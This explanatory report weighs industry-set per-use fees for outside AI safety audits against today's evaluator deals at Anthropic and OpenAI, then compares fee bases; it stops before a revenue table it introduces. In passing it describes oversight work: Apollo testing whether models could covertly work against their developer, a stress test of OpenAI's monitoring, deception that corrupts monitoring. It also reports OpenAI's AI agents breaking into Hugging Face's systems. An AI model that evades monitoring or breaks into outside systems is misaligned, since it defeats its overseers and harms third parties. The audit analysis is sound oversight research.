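# Per-use fees set by the AI industry to pay for outside safety audits, and whether they are efficient

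## What a per-use audit fee is and how to judge it

A per-use audit fee is a charge on each unit of use of an AI model that pays for outside safety audits of AI developers, the companies that train models and sell their use. An auditor is any outside body that checks a developer's models or safety practices; people in the field often say "evaluator" or "assessor" instead. A government could impose the fee, or developers could set it together, by agreement or through a body they control. A fee set by developers is called an industry-set fee, and the concern is that firms deciding what to pay for their own scrutiny may choose an amount that is bad for everyone else.

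Suppose five developers sign such an agreement. Each developer pays one cent into a fund for every million tokens its customers use. The fund hires auditors, sends them into all five companies and publishes their findings.

### From the user's bill to the audit report

A token is the unit in which a language model processes text: a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. As a rough guide for English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 75 words. Developers charge one rate for input tokens, which the customer sends, and usually a higher one for output tokens, which the model generates. Output tokens include the "reasoning" tokens that the model produces before its answer, which the customer pays for even though they don't appear in the answer.

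Suppose a lawyer sends a 15,000-word contract, about 20,000 tokens, to OpenAI's top model and gets back 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the lawyer owes 20 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output. The audit fee on those 24,000 tokens is about a fortieth of a cent, or 0.06 percent of the 40-cent bill. Google's Gemini 4 Neon costs less, at $3 and $15 per million tokens according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. The same job would cost 12 cents there, and the same fee would be 0.2 percent of the bill. This comparison assumes that both models split the contract into the same number of tokens, but models differ in how they split text.

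At the end of each month, the developer adds up its tokens and pays the fund, and somebody has to check the count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) points out that pay-per-token pricing gives sellers a financial reason to misreport how many tokens a model used. Sellers gain by overstating the count to customers, but a developer would gain by understating it to the fund, since it pays for every token it reports. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of government taxes on tokens, proposes that the cloud companies whose machines run the models keep independent logs, so that tax authorities can compare them with the developers' figures. An industry fund could do the same, but this would not be a complete fix, because the paper also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to audit token counts reliably from outside. For now,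 the checker would have to see how the model generates its text.

A common pool is a fund that collects fees from many firms, then chooses and pays the auditors itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one called the "AI Assessment Fund". Under the familiar alternative, auditee-pays, the audited firm chooses and pays its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting a developer pick its auditor creates a conflict of interest, but it favours compulsory liability insurance as the remedy, not a pool. At present, developers and auditors mostly deal with each other directly. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026.

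A pool prevents a company from deciding whether to rehire an auditor based on the auditor's verdict, but it does not make the auditor independent of the industry. Who runs the pool matters about as much as having one, because if the five developers appoint the fund's managers, they can still favor lenient auditors or keep the fee too low to pay for thorough audits.

### What the auditors would examine

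*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the audits that the fee should pay for. It defines "frontier" AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

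The audit covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour by the AI system;
- theft of models or user data;
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI.

Its proper subject is the whole company. An auditor can establish that a flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier model that only the staff use, or a poorly guarded server that holds the model itself. (Staff use of that kind may also generate no customer bill, and so no fee.)

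What an audit can establish depends on how much the auditors are allowed to examine. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough prices.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What can still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested by sending it requests; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
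| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial inside access to key systems; safety records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; any process or decision they ask about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
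| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet imagined | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues estimate these prices "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible as of January 2026. The audit ends in a report that states its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version.

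At AAL-3, the scheme requires payment to come from a source other than the audited companies. It is unclear whether a pool funded by those companies would qualify, since the money still comes from them even though no single firm pays for its own audit. The paper lists industry-wide levies among the alternatives to auditee-pays and says that even a small levy could support a large expansion of auditing. But it endorses no payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

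### How the fee differs from a tax, a membership due and an audit bill

Governments are already considering taxes on tokens, which are easy to confuse with an audit fee. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a token tax among the options for American lawmakers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill whose token tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A legislature sets a tax, can compel everyone to pay it, and can spend the proceeds on anything. With an industry-set fee, the developers that pay it also set the rate, the money goes to audits, and a developer that never signed the agreement owes nothing.

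A flat membership due costs every member the same, while a per-use fee rises with sales. At one cent per million tokens, a developer would pay $10,000 a year if it sold a trillion tokens and $10 million if it sold a quadrillion. A per-use fee also slightly raises the cost of supplying each additional token. A flat due does not, so it gives a firm that has already decided to stay in business little reason to change its price. However, a large flat due may keep small developers out of the market altogether.

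A firm that pays for a single audit is buying a service for itself, and it can save the money by skipping the audit. In a per-use scheme, developers owe the fee whether or not auditors visit them that year, so they don't save money by avoiding a visit.

### Why developers would buy too few audits on their own

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who did not pay cannot easily be excluded. A safety audit is only partly a public good. Some of its value goes to the audited company, which may learn of a flaw before it causes an expensive accident and can show the report to a cautious customer. But others benefit too. A hospital that reads a credible report on one developer may become more willing to use AI from any of them. Auditors who have worked inside several companies can carry good practices from one to the next, as Brundage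 and colleagues point out. Even people who have never used an AI model benefit if the audit stops one from helping a criminal.

The relative size of these parts is disputed. Brundage and colleagues also argue that a good audit result helps a developer win contracts from its rivals. To the extent that this is true, developers have a selfish reason to buy audits and don't need a joint fee. The case for pooling is strongest where customers judge the industry as a whole, so that one company's scandal makes customers wary of every company.

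Free riding means enjoying the benefit of shared audits without paying for them. Suppose an audit programme costs $1 million and is worth $400,000 to each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, though together they would gain $2 million in benefits. If all five share the cost, each pays $200,000 and gains $200,000 overall. But a developer that leaves the other four to split the bill gains the full $400,000. Because all five have this incentive, the programme may never start. Free riding could also do harm beyond the lost funding. Brundage and colleagues warn that partial participation would put responsible developers at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the industry's weakest links.

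An agreement on a common fee can solve this problem, provided that each firm's payment depends on the others paying too. But it does nothing for people outside the agreement. External harm is damage from AI use to people who are neither the seller nor the user. For example, if a criminal uses a model to break into a clinic, patients who never bought anything from the developer lose their privacy. Suppose another $1 million of auditing would be worth $800,000 to the five developers together and would spare outsiders $3 million of harm. The auditing would be worth doing, but the developers would turn it down because they would count only their own costs and benefits. This is the main reason to expect an industry-set fee to be too low.

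The effects of a fee also depend on market power, which is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost of supplying one more unit. For example, a developer might charge $10 for a million tokens that cost it $4 to provide. It then loses $6 of profit on every million tokens it fails to sell, so it has reason to resist any fee that drives customers away. Users also have reason to object, because the $10 price already deters some people who would have paid $4, and adding a fee deters more. But rivals who all face the same fee may find it easier to raise their prices together, so the fee could benefit them for reasons unrelated to safety.

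Pass-through is the share of a fee that ends up in the price users pay. If a fee of 10 cents raises the price by 7 cents, pass-through is 70 percent, and the remaining 3 cents come out of the developer's margin.

### Four tests for an industry-set fee

An industry-set fee has to do well on four measures: how much auditing it pays for, how truthful the audits are, how close it is to the efficient fee, and how it affects prices and rivals. It can do well on some of these and fail on others.

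The amount of auditing looks like the easiest criterion to satisfy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its remarks on the third quarter of 2026 that its model APIs, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) reports the figure and cautions that Google does not say exactly what it counts as a processed token. At that rate, a fee of one cent per million tokens would raise about $168 million a year from Google alone, enough for more than 150 audits at $1 million each. Qualified people are probably scarcer than money, since Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce for frontier safety evaluation at only a few hundred full-time staff. It is therefore sensible to measure how many audits are completed, and at which assurance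 level, rather than how much money is in the fund.

Truthfulness means that auditors find serious problems and report them even when the news is bad. Auditors can fail because they are too eager to please or because they lack access. An honest AAL-1 report may still miss everything the company chose to hide. The best evidence of truthfulness comes from a second, independent check of the same facts, which shows how often the original auditor left something out.

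The efficient fee is the one that maximises developers' profits plus users' gains minus external harm. A user's gain is whatever the service is worth to them beyond its price. Raising the fee pays for more audits, which prevent harm and may win trust. It also makes AI more expensive, which discourages some harmful use but also some useful work. At the efficient fee, the losses from adding one more cent would equal the gains. Developers who set the fee together would choose the one that maximises their combined profits, which need not be the same. Their choice could be too low because their profits don't reflect outsiders' losses, or too high if they use the fee to disguise a price rise.

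The fee's effect on prices and competition depends mostly on its size. The lawyer would not notice a fee of one cent per million tokens on either model. At one dollar per million, if the developers passed the whole fee on to customers, the Astra bill of 40 cents would rise by 6 percent and the Gemini bill of 12 cents by 20 percent. A developer of expensive models could vote for that fee because it would hurt its cheaper competitor more. A developer outside the agreement would pay nothing and could take customers from both.

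## How outside evaluators of AI companies are paid today

As of late 2026, each AI developer makes its own deals with outside evaluators. The developer picks the evaluator, negotiates what the evaluator's staff may see and publish, and often supplies the computers they work on. Cash is a smaller part of these deals than one might expect, and some evaluators refuse it. A fund financed by per-use fees could therefore take over paying evaluators without gaining any say over their access.

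### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites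 TechCrunch.

METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. For example, if METR's proof that a safeguard is weak depended on a detail of the model's architecture, Anthropic could have that detail redacted. METR could still publish its conclusion and say that it considers the redaction unjustified, but readers would have no way to tell who was right.

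These terms came out of hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

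Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review. This gives SecureBio a reason to care how Anthropic receives its work, even if nobody at Anthropic means to apply pressure.

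Anthropic compares the METR arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A bank inspector works for a public authority, and the bank can neither choose the inspector nor end the inspection.

### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would place staff inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement at length, along with Apollo's publication terms. Transluce sets out its conditions in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for doing well, and a checkpoint is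 a saved copy of a model from some stage of its training.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months inside OpenAI for a team of six; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, minus confidential information |
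| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, minus confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | A report on released models only, minus confidential information |
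| Goodfire | Training runs, with tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Access to internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can raise the matter with OpenAI's executives and with the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

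That committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce will tell the public nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if one of them proves riskier than any model the company sells.

Apollo's terms restrict a different kind of evidence, the information it gets from OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records itself or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

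METR's two agreements show how much an audit depends on the access a company grants. METR has free access to much of Anthropic, but at OpenAI it has access to only one training run, within which it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed for an alignment assessment. A second, broader METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope. A common pool that hired METR to audit both companies would face the same difference unless the developers had promised equal access when they joined.

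OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors before it signed anything. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four priority areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it also means the public may first hear of a problem after the company can describe it as solved.

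### Where the money comes from

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. According to OpenAI, the compensation can be direct payment or credits that cover the cost of using its models, and it never depends on the results. This policy rules out paying for a good verdict, but a developer could still pay in full for a bad one and choose a different assessor next time.

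Prices are hard to find, and the contracts may be one reason. The sample clauses OpenAI published in 2025 make the terms of the agreement itself confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing research from the work. The new terms for Apollo and Transluce improve on this by letting OpenAI request specific redactions and letting the evaluators discuss the effect of those redactions.

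Transluce and its staff take no payment for their pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. The general offer of compensation does not prove that the other three accepted any.

METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a substantial sum for a nonprofit of its kind. The money will pay for risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems and research on what AI systems can do without human help. Commitments are promises and may cover several years, so the figure can't be treated as annual income. If METR spent it all on audits at $1 million each, it could pay for about 70. A fee of one cent per million tokens on Google's API traffic alone would raise more than twice the $71 million every year.

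Commercial evaluators have other sources of income, which create other conflicts of interest. Apollo Research has become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It advertises Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, on its *About Apollo* page. A developer that Apollo audits could also become its customer or competitor.

Goodfire is even closer to being a supplier. thezvi says its agreement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. An evaluator that its client might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, although turning down a deal of this size suggests that Goodfire values its independence. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off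 periods.

The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI together include twelve of the sector's few hundred specialists. Much of the work depends on a few organisations. In just over two weeks in October and November 2026, for example, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and an account of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran that test and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities. New money would raise salaries before it produced many new auditors, because people need time to learn this work.

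Four competing AI developers have voluntarily accepted the same auditor for a joint exercise at least once, without a joint fund. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

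As of late November 2026, none of the arrangements described here pools money from several developers or charges a fee on tokens, though a small pilot of either scheme could exist unannounced. The best-known audits of the two companies at the centre of the debate run on separate agreements, and the plans for a common pool are still proposals.

### How free credits can create dependence

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company it evaluates. The clearest case is the inquiry into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days on site and ended up with six.

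The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about as much as an entire audit costs at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. A per-use fee should therefore cover model use as well as salaries.

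If OpenAI charges more for its models than they cost to run, giving an evaluator $400,000 of credits costs it less than giving $400,000 in cash. The credits are still worth the full $400,000 to an evaluator that would otherwise have to buy the same usage. A developer can therefore make itself important to an evaluator for less money by giving credits instead of cash.

The credits also tie the evaluator to the developer's products. The investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If models in that family tend to miss the same things, the analysis may have missed them too. The investigators' more basic complaint was that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details. With cash, they could have tried another company's model as a check, although OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's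 systems process its confidential logs.

METR could probably have afforded the bill, since $400,000 is less than 1 percent of the commitments it announced that August. But it can get access to an unreleased model only from the company that made it. An evaluator whose research and reputation depend on seeing such models early has a lot to lose if a developer stops giving it access. Evaluators know this, so it can affect them even if the developer never makes a threat.

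Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is achievable with enough outside money, but operational independence is harder when the developer supplies the evaluators' laptops and desks and every system they examine.

METR has published security weaknesses that its staff found at Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives some reassurance that the companies' hospitality has not kept it entirely quiet. But finding out what else its reports left out would take a second team with the same access.

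### What governments have asked for

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and had no legal force. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, as quoted by ITPro, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls and that its November programme supports this commitment.

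In describing the pledge, neither company says who would pay. A developer that promises to "partner" with an auditor will normally choose the auditor and negotiate the cost with it, so the accord is consistent with existing arrangements. It would also be consistent with a common pool, if the signatories chose to set one up. They include several of the largest developers, which would make them a natural group to agree on a fee, but neither company describes a commitment to do so.

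California has focused on who is qualified to evaluate AI companies. Its legislature passed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, and the Assembly approved the final amendments on 30 August. The bill requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Stan describes these as bodies that can test frontier models before release.

Certification could make it harder for a developer to pick an undemanding auditor, if the state rejects weak applicants. Auditors who could lose their certificate for poor work would also have something to protect besides their next contract. But if a law defines who may audit and lets the parties decide who pays, the audited company will most likely pay, because it needs the report.

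The industry's own guidance also lets the developer decide when to call in an outside assessor and how deep the assessment should go. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier developers, says that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. One job it gives assessors is confirmation, which means checking whether the developer's own assessment was sound.

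### The complaint about hired referees, and the reply

Critics say that developers are choosing their own referees, and most of the recent criticism concerns OpenAI. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says outright that its own access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves assessors' staff in many cases, can choose which employees they speak to, and gives each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which readers may want to bear in mind, but the terms it criticises appear in the assessors' own announcements.)

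Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also argued that interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. Apollo's terms may discourage employees from sharing bad news, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

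*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, adds that OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

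OpenAI answers that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Anthropic argues more generally for confidentiality, saying that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

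Security is a good reason for background checks and for keeping dangerous details out of public reports. It is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to decide which employees an assessor may talk to, since the assessors have already passed its screening and accepted limits on what they publish. Standards are indeed missing, but Anthropic lacked them too and gave METR considerably more access.

Developers can also argue that they have chosen good evaluators, since METR, Apollo and Transluce would probably be on any independent fund's shortlist. The direct evidence so far that paying one's own auditor distorts reports comes from other industries. Paying evaluators from a common pool would stop a developer from dropping one that embarrassed it, but the developer would still approve the staff, draw up the list of employees and control the logins unless it had signed away those powers too.

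## Proposals for a common fund and the choice of what to charge on

Santeri Koivula, a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, and Alejandro Tlaie, a fellow at SaferAI, proposed a common fund called the AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. It would charge the largest AI developers based on their capital spending, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The charge would therefore fall on building rather than use, but a fund financed by per-use fees could work the same way.

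### How the AI Assessment Fund would work

The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, for example by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund, with input from the industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie say this would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

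The fund would decide who qualifies as an independent auditor, based on experience and internal security, and approve the methods auditors use. It would then choose and pay the auditors. Each company's auditor would have to step down after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Auditors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

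Under rotation, an auditor loses the client on a fixed date whatever it reports, so it gains little by softening its findings. But a new auditor needs months to learn a company's systems, and a fund with five members would soon be rotating the same few auditors among them.

The sanctions are a weaker part of the plan. A voluntary fund can punish a member only in ways the member has agreed to, and its harshest penalty is probably expulsion, which a company that wanted to escape scrutiny might welcome.

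### The contributions at 2026 spending levels

Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05 percent of capital spending on general-purpose AI, or 50 cents for every $1,000. They put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They say this is close to what the average S&P 500 company pays for financial audits.

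Spending has since exceeded that range. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the companies' October forecasts for all of 2026, and the last column applies the 0.05 percent rate to them.

| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
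| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

These contributions are upper limits, because the plan covers only spending on general-purpose AI, and the companies' capital spending also includes things like Amazon's warehouses. Somebody would have to decide how much of each data centre serves AI, and the owner would have a reason to give a low figure. Estimates of total capital spending also differ. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending at over $515 billion, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report, puts it at $496.7 billion. The difference probably comes from how each treats leased equipment, and it would change total contributions to the fund by about $9 million.

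More seriously, the table leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power. When Amazon builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the capital spending is mostly Amazon's. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. A fee on capital spending could therefore miss most of the computing used by one of the companies that most need auditing.

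The fund could charge on all computing costs, whether the developer owns or rents the machines, and give companies that rent out machines a deduction so that nobody pays twice. About half of Anthropic's computing commitments fall due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. At a rate of 0.05 percent, Anthropic would owe roughly $50 million a year.

### Five possible fee bases

A fund could charge on capital spending. The table compares this option with charging on tokens, usage revenue, or the computing power used for training, and with a flat due.

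| Fee base | What it discourages | How to measure it, and how to avoid it | How well it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Long answers, long reasoning and cheap bulk use | The developer's own meters; it can under-report or change how its model splits text | Misuse may grow with use, but harmless and dangerous tokens cost the same |
| Usage revenue | Paid use, compared with free or bundled use | Financial accounts; a seller can bundle AI with other software | Follows commercial success; misses internal use |
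| Capital spending | Building data centres instead of renting them | Financial accounts; a developer can rent, or label a building as non-AI | Follows expansion plans, not what models can do |
| Training compute | Large training runs | Data-centre records; a developer can split a run or stay just under a threshold | Catches powerful new models before release; misses later misuse and efficient training |
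| Flat due | Joining the scheme | A list of members; a developer can stay out | Not at all, though it can guarantee each member a basic audit |

Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that what a government taxes should depend on the tax's purpose. A charge meant to discourage harm should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, and on something the payer can reduce. A charge meant to pay for oversight can instead fall on whatever creates the need for oversight, such as training a frontier model. A precedent for this kind of charge is the fees that American tobacco companies pay to help fund their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration.

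They also warn that a charge on tokens misses much of model training and may push companies towards unmetered computing. Charging on purchases of data-centre time would cover both training and use, but large companies could avoid the charge by building their own data centres. A fee on capital spending has the opposite loophole, since companies could avoid it by renting data-centre time instead of building.

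A fee on sales can miss the most dangerous work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in a cyber evaluation, as METR reported the following month. No customer was paying for the tokens they used, so a fee on billed tokens or revenue would have raised nothing from them. A developer might also train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, realise the danger and never sell access to it. The model would still need protection from thieves, but it would bring in no fee. A charge on training compute would raise money from training that model, but it would raise just as much from a harmless model of the same size.

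The choice of what to charge on matters less if the fee exists only to raise money. At a rate like 0.1 percent, the fee on a $1 billion training run is $1 million, which would not deter anyone from starting it. The fund can also spend money raised from one system on auditing another. For example, fees from a popular chatbot can pay for an inspection of an unreleased model that earns nothing. The fund needs a fee base that is easy to verify and a rule that sends auditors to the greatest risk rather than to the largest payer.

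Under a revenue fee, a developer that trained powerful models for years before selling anything could belong to the scheme without paying into it. Spending rules can't fix this, but a small flat due on top of the main fee would. For example, $600,000 a year would cover an AAL-1 audit, the most basic kind, at the top of the price range that Brundage and colleagues estimate.

### Why tokens are awkward to charge on

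*Position* has the fullest discussion of how to meter tokens, but its tax is meant to support public revenue as AI replaces workers whose wages governments now tax, not to pay for audits. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill and would fall only on final consumers, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. An audit fund should not copy that exemption, since Anthropic, for one, sells largely to businesses.

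An industry fund would have the same measurement problems. Token counts for the same sentence differ between languages and between models. If the fund charged one cent per million tokens everywhere, users of some languages would pay more for the same work. *Position* suggests separate rates for different languages and families of models, but the fund would then have to negotiate every rate with the companies that pay it.

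When the cloud company's logs can't confirm a developer's token count, the paper proposes charging the developer a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Inspectors would look inside the system that generates the text only if that failed too. The paper acknowledges that both the standard amounts and checks from outside are still unsolved research problems. A developer can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, or hide reasoning tokens from the checker. The cloud company also may not be neutral. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Anthropic's suppliers include Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and according to Mint, some of its suppliers have invested in it or will.

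An audit fund could check a company's token counter more easily than a tax office could, because it already sends people inside the company and the check could happen during the same visit. An accountant would be better for this job than the safety auditors, because the fees based on that count pay the auditors.

Per-use fees would miss self-hosted models. If a bank downloads a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces) and runs it on its own machines, there is no bill and no cloud company to keep records. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. That would be an elaborate system for collecting a small audit fee, and it would charge the wrong company, since the bank didn't train the model. The most useful time to audit the model was also before anyone could download it. To raise money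 from developers who give their models away, a fund would do better to charge them when they train or release a model.

Token counts also grow much faster than sales. Google's count of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute was four times the figure of a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Google Cloud's revenue roughly doubled over that year, though the comparison is loose because cloud revenue includes many things besides AI models. A fee fixed in cents per token would have raised four times as much money, whether or not audits needed it. A fee set as a percentage of revenue avoids this, and accountants already know how to check revenue.

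### What 0.1 percent of revenue would pay for

Suppose the fee is 0.1 percent of revenue, or $1 for every $1,000. Anthropic's revenue is public because the company has filed a prospectus to sell its shares. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the figures from the amended filing. OpenAI is still private, and the revenue figures below come from unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

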